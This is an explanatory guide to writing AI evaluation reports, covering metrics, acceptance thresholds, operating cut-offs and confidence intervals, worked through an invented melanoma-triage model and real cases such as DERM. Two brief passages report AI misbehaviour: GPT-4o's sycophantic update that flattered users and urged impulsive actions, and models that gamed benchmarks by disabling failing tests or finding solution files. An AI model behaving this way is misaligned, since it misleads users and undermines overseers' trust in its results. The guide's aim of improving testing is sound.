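# Evaluation reports for AI models: metrics, acceptance criteria and thresholds

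## What an evaluation report is and the terms it uses

In an evaluation report, a tester explains how they tested an AI model, what they measured, what result they would have accepted and why. The report matters because most of the people who decide whether to use a model never see the test. For example, a hospital that buys software for reading X-rays cannot rerun the developer's trial, so its managers must judge from the report whether the software is good enough for their own patients.

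The provider is the organisation that develops a model or system and supplies it to others, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work. Providers write reports on their own products, and outside evaluators such as testing firms, government agencies and university researchers also write them. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot, run from Singapore, that matched 17 deployers of generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Deployers read the results to decide whether to go ahead, auditors read them to check a provider's account against its evidence, and regulators read them to see whether the provider has met its legal duties. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, also lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists as users of evaluation reports,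 and few of these readers will recompute the results.

Readers usually can't compare one report with another. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result (a benchmark is a fixed, shared set of test tasks). Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5% tolerance in 51.9% of cases. So it matters who wrote the report, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer or deployer.

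### An example: triage of skin lesions

The following example and its figures are invented. A company has trained a model on photographs of moles and other skin lesions, and a group of general practices wants to use it. A doctor or nurse photographs a lesion that worries the patient. The model turns the photograph into a score between 0 and 1, which the practice uses to decide on referral, not to diagnose the patient. If the score is above a set value, the software flags the lesion and the practice refers the patient urgently to a dermatologist. Otherwise the patient stays in ordinary care.

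The company tests the model on 10,000 lesions, each from a different patient and each with a confirmed diagnosis. Of these, 200 are melanomas, the most dangerous of the common skin cancers, and 9,800 are benign.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign | 1,176 | 8,624 | 9,800 |
| Total | 1,356 | 8,644 | 10,000 |

A practice manager needs more than this table to decide whether to buy. Twenty people with melanoma got no flag, and how serious that is depends on what happens to them next and on how many melanomas the doctors would have missed unaided. The 1,176 false alarms may be a nuisance in a region with plenty of dermatologists and a serious problem where the urgent queue is already full.

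### The chain from use to verdict

A reader needs six things, in this order, to turn those counts into a decision: the intended use, a harm that could follow from it, the error that would cause the harm, a metric that counts the error, an acceptance threshold for the metric, and a verdict.

The triage model's use is to sort patients in general practice. One possible harm is that a melanoma spreads while the patient waits in the ordinary queue, and the error behind it is a melanoma the model fails to flag. The metric could be the share of melanomas the model flags, and the acceptance threshold is the lowest share the practices will accept, given the harm. The verdict comes from comparing the measured share with the threshold, allowing for the size of the test. A second chain starts from the same use, but its error is a false alarm, which can cause needless worry, lead to needless biopsies,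 and take urgent appointments that someone else needed. This chain requires its own metric and threshold, and a model can pass on one chain and fail on the other.

The first half of this is risk assessment and the second half is measurement. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that people often conflate the two, and it uses "evaluation" only for the empirical part, which tests whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions. The distinction is sound, but a report needs both halves, since the harm is the only reason to prefer one threshold to another. Some evaluators write down the connection as a "risk model", a theory of how the thing they measure could lead to real-world harm. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists it as an open question whether all evaluations should have one, because some, such as runs on public benchmarks, are not meant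 to measure risk. Leaving out a risk model is reasonable for a leaderboard but harder to defend in a report that concludes with a verdict of "acceptable".

Starting with an available metric and working back to a use tends to go wrong, because different users of the same model can need different metrics. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, gives the example of software that screens job applicants in its *Best Practice* (2026). One employer wants to avoid missing strong candidates and another wants to keep weak ones out, so they need different metrics. The Network therefore tells evaluators to decide what they are evaluating for before they develop or run anything. It also recommends preregistration, in which the testers document, review and approve the experiments and a draft of the report before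 they start work with the model.

A release process can miss a known risk if no evaluation measures it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made the model markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that staff had been discussing this risk for some time and that the company's published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no evaluation in the release process tracked it. Results from the existing evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it, though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it within days.

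In this case, the people in charge were familiar with the use, the harm and the error, but they had no metric for the error. OpenAI did not count sycophantic answers, so it could not set a limit on them and based its decision on the numbers it had. One of those was close to useless for this purpose, because a trial that records whether people like the answers will not reliably catch a model that is too eager to please. The testers' unease was better evidence, but nobody had agreed beforehand how much unease would stop a launch. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when other metrics look good. That seems right, because a rough criterion that the testers had agreed on in advance would have helped more here than another precise metric of something else.

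### Construct, metric, protocol, criterion

The construct is the quality that an evaluation is meant to measure, as distinct from the score used to represent it. For the triage model, the construct is roughly the ability to tell melanomas from harmless lesions in photographs taken in general practice. A metric is a defined quantity that testers compute from the results. Two examples are sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, and specificity, the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged.

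Two kinds of mistake can arise between construct and metric. If the company had scored its model against one dermatologist's opinion of each photograph instead of a confirmed diagnosis, it would have measured agreement with that dermatologist. This would be a failure of construct validity, meaning that the test does not measure what the tester claims. If all 10,000 photographs came from a hospital clinic with expert photographers and good lighting, the test might measure the right skill but still mislead a general practice. This would be a failure of external validity, meaning that results from the test conditions do not carry over to real ones.

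The evaluation protocol is the full procedure, made up of the data, the settings, any prompts, the number of runs and the scoring method. Two testers who use the same metric but different protocols can get different results from the same model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses the word "evaluation" for a single set of tasks, and notes that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" only for the whole testing activity.

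An acceptance criterion is a statement, made before testing, of the result a model must show for a given use. It must specify the metric, the protocol, the use and a number, called the acceptance threshold.

### Two numbers that both go by "threshold"

The acceptance threshold is different from the operating cut-off, which is the model score above which the software treats a case as positive. In the triage example, patients who score above the cut-off go to the urgent queue. Many machine-learning papers call the cut-off a "decision threshold" or just "the threshold", so a reader who finds "threshold: 0.5" in a report could easily mistake it for a standard that the model has met.

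The software applies the cut-off to each of the 10,000 test photographs and then to each new patient's photograph. A person compares the overall test result with the acceptance threshold once. If the company lowers the cut-off, the software flags more lesions. It may catch some of the 20 missed melanomas, but it will probably also send more people with harmless moles to the dermatologist. If the practices lower the acceptance threshold for sensitivity, the software still flags the same lesions, but a worse model can pass.

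The cut-off and the acceptance threshold interact. The counts in the table hold for one cut-off only. A company that has seen its test results could lower the cut-off until sensitivity meets the acceptance threshold, and then report a pass without mentioning the extra false alarms. A deployer that changes the cut-off after purchase, say to shorten a waiting list, may be running a configuration that the report doesn't cover. A report should give both the cut-off and the acceptance threshold, with the reason for each and the date the tester fixed them.

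Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models use "threshold" in another sense. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

### The model and the system around it

Evaluating a model is also different from evaluating a system built on it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that existing definitions leave the boundary between the two unclear. They propose that for today's neural networks, the model is the trained parameters and architecture, and the system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) instead defines a system as a model situated in an application, and a model as what remains when deployment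 is ignored. For most purposes, the two definitions cover the same things.

In the triage example, the model is the network that turns a photograph into a score. The system includes the camera, any check for blurred pictures, the screen that the nurse reads and the link to the referral service. Under Sun and colleagues' definition, the operating cut-off also seems to belong to the system, since changing it requires no retraining. The results in the table above are therefore for the model plus one system setting. They include no evidence about what happens when a nurse overrides a flag or a referral doesn't arrive.

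The distinction between a model and a system can affect who is held responsible for an output. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which the developers of an application called AlienChat were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the underlying model's developer because system-level components had elicited the output.

Testers have mostly tested models rather than whole systems. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that users experience AI's features and risks through applications. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose the inner workings and the parts may not be separable. It acknowledges that if a system can search the internet, a test of its memory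 becomes a test of its searching, much as a calculator makes a person look better at arithmetic. This matters a good deal to someone who wants to know what the model itself can do, but hardly matters to a deployer as long as the tested system is the one it will run.

Partnership on AI, a non-profit that publishes guidance on documenting machine learning, warns that models may work badly together even if each has been thoroughly tested. It says testers should look at how the models' errors interact.

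### From model cards to the Pentagon's frameworks

Publishing such information in a standard form is a recent practice. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018, presented at a conference in January 2019) proposed that developers release each trained model with a model card, a record of one or two pages. The card has sections on intended and out-of-scope uses, metrics, test data, and results for different groups of people. The proposal covers the choice of metrics well. Under the proposal, developers should choose metrics that reflect the model's potential real-world impact and explain why they preferred them to others.

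The "decision thresholds" that Mitchell and colleagues ask for in model cards are operating cut-offs, not acceptance criteria. Their worked example is a detector of smiling faces, with four error rates reported at a cut-off of 0.5. They found that it wrongly detected smiles on older men much more often than on other groups, and suggested that it might suit an application that picks out fun moments in photographs. They did not give an error rate that would make it unfit even for that use. In their scheme, a card accompanies a model after a review has found that the foreseeable benefits outweigh the foreseeable risks, so someone has already judged the model acceptable. They also admitted that a card's usefulness depends on the integrity of the people who write it. Partnership on AI later built on model cards and a similar proposal called FactSheets. Its sample questions on evaluation cover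 the datasets, the method and the results, but not what result would have been good enough.

Defence officials approached the problem through procurement. In May 2024, the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced non-binding frameworks for testing AI models, their integration with human users and other systems, and their operation in the field (CDAO, 2024). The department's guidance lists correctness, robustness, explainability and uncertainty as separate things to test. This improves on a single accuracy figure, since a model can be right on average and still fail when the input changes slightly, or give wrong answers with high confidence. But the list doesn't set acceptable values. In December, the department issued a manual that assigns responsibilities and sets procedures for operational testing of AI-enabled systems (DoD, 2024). In March 2026,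 it was still looking for a system that could test whether models meet specified criteria, according to Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026).

Civilian guidance has followed the same order, with dimensions first and acceptable values later or not at all. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from early 2026, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge", and in August NIST was still inviting comments on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves the interpretation of results out of its best-practice document. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada proposes that a report include at least intent, method, model specifications, limitations and conflicts of interest, but its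 list has no entry for what result would have been acceptable. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator, is an exception because it discusses what scores are good enough, though it says the answer depends on context. There is a decent reason most guidance leaves this out. As the AI Verify Foundation observes, people tolerate less error in a clinical application than in a customer service chatbot, so an author writing for every use can name robustness as a thing to test, but only someone who knows the particular use can set an acceptable score.

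## Choosing performance metrics

Whoever sets the acceptable score must also choose the metric, and this choice can determine whether a model passes. In the invented results above, the triage model has lower accuracy than software that never flags anyone, but much higher sensitivity.

Testers can first define the construct and name the possible errors, then judge how serious each error is, pick metrics that measure the serious errors separately, and write down which metrics they rejected and why. The last step takes only a paragraph, but readers need it because a provider that computes ten metrics can usually find one that makes its model look good.

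### Errors and what they cost

The triage model's construct is telling melanomas from harmless lesions. The company must still say whether a melanoma that has not yet grown below the top layer of skin counts, and whether the model gets credit for flagging another kind of skin cancer. The second question doesn't arise in the example because it includes only melanomas and benign lesions.

Suppose one missed melanoma does as much harm as *w* false alarms. Measured in false alarms, the total harm from the model's 20 misses and 1,176 false alarms is 20*w* + 1,176. Software that never flags anything misses all 200 melanomas, so its total harm is 200*w*. The model does less harm when *w* is above 1,176 / 180, or about 6.5. The software that flags nothing has higher accuracy because accuracy gives the two errors equal weight (*w* = 1), but few doctors would consider a missed melanoma no more harmful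 than a false alarm.

Choosing *w* is harder. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A surgeon who chooses advanced surgery whenever the probability is at least 10% accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. The researchers discussed the decision with clinicians from several countries and arrived at cut-offs ranging from 5% to 40%. At 5%, a surgeon accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations per necessary one, and at 40%, up to 1.5. Reasonable experts can therefore choose weights that differ more than tenfold for the same decision, so a report that uses a single weight should state whose judgement it reflects.

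Some people object to setting such a weight at all. In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) point out that any such weight assumes a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. The objection is serious, but the practices can't avoid it by declining to name a number, because any cut-off they choose means accepting some number of false alarms for each extra melanoma found.

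### What each metric counts

In the formulas below, TP (true positives) is the 180 melanomas the model flagged, FN (false negatives) is the 20 melanomas it missed, FP (false positives) is the 1,176 benign lesions it flagged, and TN (true negatives) is the 8,624 benign lesions it did not flag.

| Metric | Formula | Triage model | Software that never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | 88.0% | 98.0% |
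| Sensitivity, or recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 90.0% | 0% |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 88.0% | 100% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | 13.3% | undefined |
| Negative predictive value | TN / (TN + FN) | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.23 | 0 |

Accuracy is misleading here because of class imbalance, meaning that one outcome is much rarer than the other. Accuracy equals prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × specificity, where prevalence is the share of cases that are melanomas. At a prevalence of 2%, accuracy is almost equal to specificity, however low the sensitivity.

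Sensitivity leaves out false alarms, so software that flags every patient scores 100%. Specificity leaves out missed melanomas, so the two metrics are informative as a pair. Neither formula includes prevalence, so both values stay fairly similar from one clinic to another as long as the melanomas are about as hard to spot.

Precision is the proportion of people sent to the dermatologist who have melanoma, which here is about 13%. This is low because only 2% of the lesions were melanomas, but a flag still raises the odds of melanoma a great deal. Precision does not account for missed melanomas, and it changes with prevalence. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 65% in a clinic where 20% of the lesions were melanomas.

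The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A more general version, F-beta, lets the tester favour one of them:

F-beta = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

Setting β to 2 gives recall more weight than precision and raises the triage model's score from 0.23 to 0.42. The formula doesn't include true negatives. If the company added 90,000 obviously harmless moles to the test and the model flagged none of them, F1 would stay at 0.23 even though specificity would rise from 88% to almost 99%.

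All these figures hold for one cut-off. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, covers every cut-off at once. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity as the cut-off moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect:

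AUROC = (pairs in which the melanoma scores higher + half of the tied pairs) / all melanoma–benign pairs

The table of counts doesn't include the scores, so a reader can work out only a range for the triage model's AUROC. There are 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of one melanoma and one benign lesion. In 180 × 8,624 of them (79.2%), the model flagged only the melanoma, so the melanoma must have scored higher. In 20 × 1,176 of them (1.2%), it flagged only the benign lesion, so the benign lesion must have scored higher. The AUROC is therefore between 0.792 and 0.988, a range that includes both mediocre and excellent models. Similarly, a reader who has only the AUROC can't tell how many melanomas the practices will miss at the cut-off they use.

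### The app that was 99.8% accurate

The Associated Press article *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (March 2025) reported the approval of DERM, a system from the British company Skin Analytics that assesses photographs of skin lesions. The advertised 99.8% was for "ruling out cancer" and is almost certainly a metric other than accuracy, although Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues treat it as accuracy. They correctly observe that melanoma is so rare in the general population that software that always answers "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

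The same number appears in NHS England's *Evaluating Pathways for AI Dermatology in Skin Cancer Detection* (2024), which an outside firm, Edge Health, wrote for the health service. The report covers 33,693 lesions, of which 835 (2.5%) were melanomas. DERM marked 776 melanomas and missed 59. It also marked 5,973 lesions that were not melanomas and left 26,885 unmarked. The negative predictive value is therefore 26,885 / 26,944, or 99.8%. Accuracy is 82.1%, below the 97.5% that software would score if it never marked a lesion.

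The analysts had good reason to choose negative predictive value. The health service mainly wanted software that could discharge patients with harmless lesions, so it needed to know whether patients could rely on an all-clear. But discharging everybody in that group would have given a negative predictive value of 97.5%, only 2.5 percentage points below a perfect score. The invented triage model also scores 99.8%, even though it misses one melanoma in ten.

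So a reader can't interpret the 99.8% without the prevalence, which the Associated Press story didn't give. The analysts first pooled 19 studies of dermatologists who examined patients face to face, with an average prevalence of 8.1%, and got a negative predictive value of 98.0%. When they repeated the analysis with studies whose prevalence was close to DERM's, they got 98.9%, so half of DERM's apparent lead had come from its lower prevalence. This fairer comparison used only two studies, with 1,714 lesions between them. If DERM kept its sensitivity and specificity in a clinic where 19.5% of lesions were melanomas, its negative predictive value would be about 98%. Dermatologists working from images got 97.6% at that average prevalence.

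NHS England's report suggests 99% as a sensible target for such software. A clinic where fewer than one lesion in 100 is a melanoma could meet that target by discharging everyone.

The word "cancer" in the claim is also a problem, because the 99.8% was for melanoma alone. According to NHS England's *Exploring the future*, around one in ten people referred with suspected skin cancer have urgent skin cancer of some kind, so the prevalence is several times higher for "cancer" than for melanoma alone. The number of misses also depends on how a miss is defined. DERM had marked 19 of the 59 missed melanomas as some other suspicious lesion, so a dermatologist would still have seen them, but it would have let the other 40 through. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies for assessing skin lesions*, Walton, Llewellyn and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published studies, counting any malignant lesion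 as a positive, and found a sensitivity of 96.1% and a specificity of 65.4%. DERM therefore raised a false alarm on about a third of the lesions that were not malignant.

Skin Analytics' more recent figures, in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*, are a negative predictive value of 99.9% and a sensitivity of 97% for melanoma. The table doesn't include specificity, which a hospital with a full urgent queue should ask for before buying.

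### What two expert groups recommend

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) sets out the consensus of a 73-member consortium on how to test image-analysis software. The consortium found that researchers often copy poor metrics from earlier work or choose a metric because it matches the formula used in training, and it rejects both practices. Instead, the tester first fills in a "problem fingerprint", a list of properties of the task, such as how rare each class is and whether some mix-ups between classes are worse than others. The tester then follows a flowchart from these properties to a set of metrics.

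For software that labels whole images, the set has up to four parts. The first is a metric for all classes together. If some errors are worse than others, Maier-Hein and colleagues generally recommend expected cost, which weights each kind of error by its harm, much as *w* did above. The second is a metric for each class, such as F-beta, because an overall figure can hide poor results on one class. The third is a metric that covers many cut-offs, because any single cut-off may be arbitrary. They recommend AUROC by default. The fourth, where the use calls for it, is a measure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies.

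Van Calster and colleagues applied two tests to 32 performance measures for models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. A measure passes the first test if it is "proper", meaning that on average no model can score better than one that gives the correct probabilities. Accuracy fails this test for most medical decisions. For example, if 100 patients each have a 20% chance of cancer and doctors refer anyone above 10%, a model that correctly estimates 20% gets all 100 referred, which is right for about 20 of them. A model that wrongly estimates 5% gets nobody referred, which is right for about 80, so it has the higher accuracy despite its worse estimates.

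The second test is whether a measure either describes statistical performance alone or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures pass both tests, 14 pass one, and only F1 fails both. For most circumstances, the group recommends AUROC, a calibration plot, a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the condition, and a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, which compares the benefits and harms of acting on a model on one scale.

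The two groups agree on AUROC and calibration but disagree about F-scores, even though five people, including Van Calster, co-wrote both papers. Their different scopes may partly explain this. Image analysts also evaluate software that outlines tumours pixel by pixel, where correctly leaving thousands of background pixels unmarked is little evidence of good performance. In triage, each true negative is a patient correctly kept out of the urgent queue, so a metric that omits 8,624 of them is hard to justify.

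They also disagree about the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every cut-off. Maier-Hein and colleagues allow average precision, a summary of that curve, in place of AUROC for some class distributions. Many researchers go further and call AUROC misleading when the condition is rare, because a model can rank patients well even though most of its alarms are false. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUROC measures only ranking, and that no AUROC threshold separates useful models from useless ones. They add that the area under the precision–recall curve depends on prevalence, ignores true negatives and has no clear interpretation. Van Calster and colleagues have the stronger argument. Still, readers of reports take a high AUROC as a sign of usefulness, so testers who report AUROC should give the number of false alarms next to it.

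One of their objections applies to the triage example. They write that a demand for "at least 90% sensitivity" has no basis in a weighing of harms, though it sounds responsible, because the cut-off needed to meet it varies with specificity and prevalence. The practices could add a limit on false alarms to guard against too many referrals, but they would still have to explain how they chose both numbers.

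For the triage model, the company could reasonably report sensitivity and specificity with the four counts behind them, precision because it determines the dermatologists' workload, and AUROC for comparing versions of the model before choosing a cut-off. It could also briefly explain why it rejected other metrics. The model has lower accuracy than software that never refers anyone urgently, F1 doesn't count the patients whom the model correctly did not refer urgently, and the negative predictive value would be 98% even if the practices referred nobody.

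### Language models and agents

Testers can't compare a letter drafted by a language model with a single known answer, as they can compare a flag with a diagnosis. The same is true of the work of an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as a web browser. The usual metric for agents is task success, the share of tasks that the agent completes. Often a program judges this by checking the final state, which can miss harmful side effects. If the program only checks for the right flight booking, it will count a task as a success even if the agent also cancelled an unrelated booking.

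A model may also have succeeded by cheating. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists cases in which models searched for benchmark answers online, disabled failing tests or found solution files left in the test environment. Each of these raises the success rate without showing the skill the tester meant to measure. The Network's best-practice document recommends cutting off internet access where the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment and reading the transcripts. These remedies also suit tests of agents, although the document is mainly about automated tests of models.

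Testers often let a model try each task several times, which makes the rule for combining the attempts part of the metric. Suppose an agent gets five independent attempts at a task and has a 60% chance of succeeding on each. The chance that at least one succeeds, a metric known as pass@5, is 99%. The chance that most succeed is 68%, and the chance that all five do is 8%. Pass@5 suits a programmer who can check every attempt and keep the good one. A company whose agent issues refunds unsupervised should care more about the chance that all five succeed. The Network likewise recommends averages for typical performance and worst-case statistics for assessing risk.

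Free-text answers need a grader, and for large tests the grader is often another language model working from a rubric, a written list of what each score requires. Such a grader sometimes fails good answers and passes bad ones. If it passes 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, a model that gives good answers half the time would score 52.5%, close to its true rate, but a model that gives them 10% of the time would score 18.5%, nearly double its true rate. The Network tells evaluators to check automated grades against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests using several graders or rubrics and measuring how far they agree. A report should include the results of the comparison with human judgements, since without them a reader can't tell how much the grader's errors affect a score.

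Construct validity is harder to establish for these systems than for the triage model, because a laboratory can usually confirm what a lesion was. The Network gives "a model's ability to answer graduate-level science questions" as an example of a construct. A high score on multiple-choice questions of that kind is evidence of that ability, but it's much weaker evidence that the model can help run a laboratory, which is closer to what a deployer might want to know.

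The document asks evaluators to define the construct precisely enough to test it, state what the definition leaves out, and measure any components separately. For instance, if the questions are in English but the model will serve Kenyan patients in Swahili, a single score mixes medical knowledge with command of a language. Evaluators should also explain their choice of tasks and metrics, compare the test with existing ones, and say whether it is meant to predict a real-world outcome or measure something abstract. Human or AI baselines help because a score of 10% may be poor on one test and impressive on another.

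Some threats to validity come from the test material. A model whose training data included the questions may score higher than it would on fresh ones. If all the leading models score near the top, the test no longer distinguishes between them. The Network also warns that deciding to automate grading can push evaluators towards qualities that are easy to score automatically. A tester might set out to measure whether legal advice is sound and end up measuring whether it cites the right statute. The best protection is to define the construct before deciding whether to automate, and to be willing to pay for human graders if the construct requires them.

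### One score or several

A single combined score makes it easier for a developer to sort 50 versions of a model and for a buyer to compare two models. It also requires only one acceptance threshold, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues acknowledge. They object that the combination fixes how much each component counts, and that it is then hard for outsiders to work out the weights. This is especially hard with F-beta, where the effect of β on the balance between precision and recall is not linear.

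The triage example shows how much the hidden weights can differ. Another hypothetical model catches only 160 of the 200 melanomas but raises just 392 false alarms.

| | Triage model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Missed melanomas | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 1,176 | 392 |
| Accuracy | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Balanced accuracy | 89.0% | 88.0% |
| F1 | 0.23 | 0.43 |

The triage model finds 20 more melanomas than its rival but raises 784 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if a missed melanoma is worse than about 39 false alarms. Balanced accuracy ranks it higher because one missed melanoma lowers that score as much as 49 false alarms do, 49 being the ratio of benign lesions to melanomas in the test set (9,800 / 200). On a test set with equal numbers of each, the same metric would count the two errors equally, although the patients' interests would be the same. With F1, the weight also depends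 on the model. Near the triage model's results, one more missed melanoma lowers F1 as much as seven or eight more false alarms do, and near the rival's results, as much as fewer than four do. Anyone who chose F1 for such a comparison is unlikely to have intended either weight.

Separate metrics don't remove the need for weights. As Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out, setting a threshold for each metric also sets priorities, because a strict limit on misses and a loose one on false alarms implies that misses matter more. But doctors and patient groups can see those thresholds and dispute them. Expected cost has much the same advantage if the tester publishes the weight, and it still gives the developer one number to sort by. Printing the four counts beside it lets readers who prefer a different weight redo the calculation.

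## Sampling error, repeated runs and reproducibility

If the company repeated its test on 10,000 other patients from the same clinics, it would get different counts. The model might catch 175 of 200 melanomas, or 185. The sensitivity of 90.0% is an estimate, so a report should give a range showing how far off it could be and list the causes of error that the range includes.

### Five sources of variation

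| Source | In the triage example | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | Another 200 people with melanoma | An ordinary confidence interval |
| Randomness in the output | Almost none, since the same photograph should get the same score | The spread across repeated runs (an ordinary interval from a single run also includes it) |
| Training seed | The company retrains the network from a different random start | The spread across several trained networks |
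| Prompt and software set-up | A different camera app or image size | The spread across several set-ups |
| Grader error | A laboratory calls a melanoma benign | No interval computed from the grades alone |

The seed is the number from which a computer generates the random choices in training. *Signal and Noise* (2025) separates the variation caused by the seed from the variation caused by the order of the training data, and measures how much scores change between successive saved versions of a model. The practices are buying one finished network, so this variation doesn't affect them until the company retrains it. The variation matters more when someone claims that one training method is better than another. A company that trains ten networks and reports whichever did best on the test set will also overstate how good that network is.

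The set-up can affect a score more than anything else in the table. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested coding agents on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. The model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of them with one scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools) and 34.9% with another. Both figures are averages of ten runs, so chance does not explain the difference, and a confidence interval for the first scaffold would not have come close to the second scaffold's result.

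More test items don't correct grader error. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) points out that sampling noise shrinks as the set of tasks grows, but a language model that grades the answers can also bias the result. The unreliable grader in the previous section reported 18.5% for a model whose true rate was 10%. With 10,000 answers, the 95% interval would run from about 17.7% to 19.3%, a narrow range that excludes the true rate.

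### An interval for 180 out of 200

A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated tests. For a share such as sensitivity, Wilson's method is a good default. It keeps every true value that would make the observed share unsurprising, meaning within 1.96 standard errors:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 200, the centre is 0.8925 and the half-width is 0.0419, so the interval runs from 85.1% to 93.4%.

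The exact method, also called Clopper–Pearson, uses the binomial distribution directly. Its lower limit is the sensitivity at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of finding 180 or more of the 200 melanomas. Its upper limit is the sensitivity at which the model would have a 2.5% chance of finding 180 or fewer. These limits are 84.98% and 93.78%. Exact intervals contain the true sensitivity at least 95% of the time, whatever its value, so they are a little wider than Wilson's. Wilson's intervals contain it close to 95% of the time on average, but can fall slightly short for some values.

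The lower limits are on opposite sides of 85%, so if the practices had set an acceptance threshold at 85%, the choice of method could have determined whether the model passed. The company should name the method before it sees the data.

Many testers use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 85.8% to 94.2% here. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which averages of large samples roughly follow a bell curve, so it is unreliable for small samples. If a model found 20 of 20 melanomas, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, whereas Wilson's would start at 83.9%. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model tests with fewer than a few hundred items, simulated tests with known success rates. The formula's intervals contained the true rate too rarely, while Wilson's method and simple Bayesian intervals did well. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust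 the Results* (2026) compared more methods on simulated and real results, and also recommends Wilson's for pass-or-fail data.

The interval for specificity is much narrower, from 87.3% to 88.6%, because the company tested 9,800 benign lesions and only 200 melanomas. A reader who sees "tested on 10,000 patients" could assume both figures are equally precise. To narrow the sensitivity interval to about two points either side, the company would need around 860 melanomas, which at 2% prevalence means photographing 43,000 lesions. It could instead collect extra melanomas from specialist clinics, but those might be easier or harder to spot than the ones in general practice.

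### Bootstrapping, and patients with several photographs

There is no simple formula for the interval around an F1 score or an AUROC. Testers can use the bootstrap instead, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population:

1. Draw 10,000 patients at random from the 10,000 in the test. After each draw, put the patient back, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Compute the metric on this new set.
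3. Repeat a few thousand times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%.

For the triage model's sensitivity, the bootstrap gives an interval of about 85.5% to 94%, close to the other intervals. The bootstrap only draws on cases in the sample, so if a test had no failures, none of the resampled sets would have any either, and the interval would have zero width.

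The bootstrap must draw whole patients, each with all their photographs, to preserve the similarity between photographs of the same person. In the triage example, each lesion comes from a different patient, so drawing single photographs gives the same result. But suppose the 200 melanoma photographs came from 50 people, with four photographs each. Pictures of the same lesion share the same skin tone, shape and lighting, so if the model misses one it will probably miss the others. In the extreme case it gets all four right or all four wrong, and the test then holds no more information than 50 photographs would. Wilson's interval for 45 out of 50 is 78.6% to 95.7%, about twice as wide as the interval for 180 out of 200. A bootstrap that drew single photographs would give the narrower interval.

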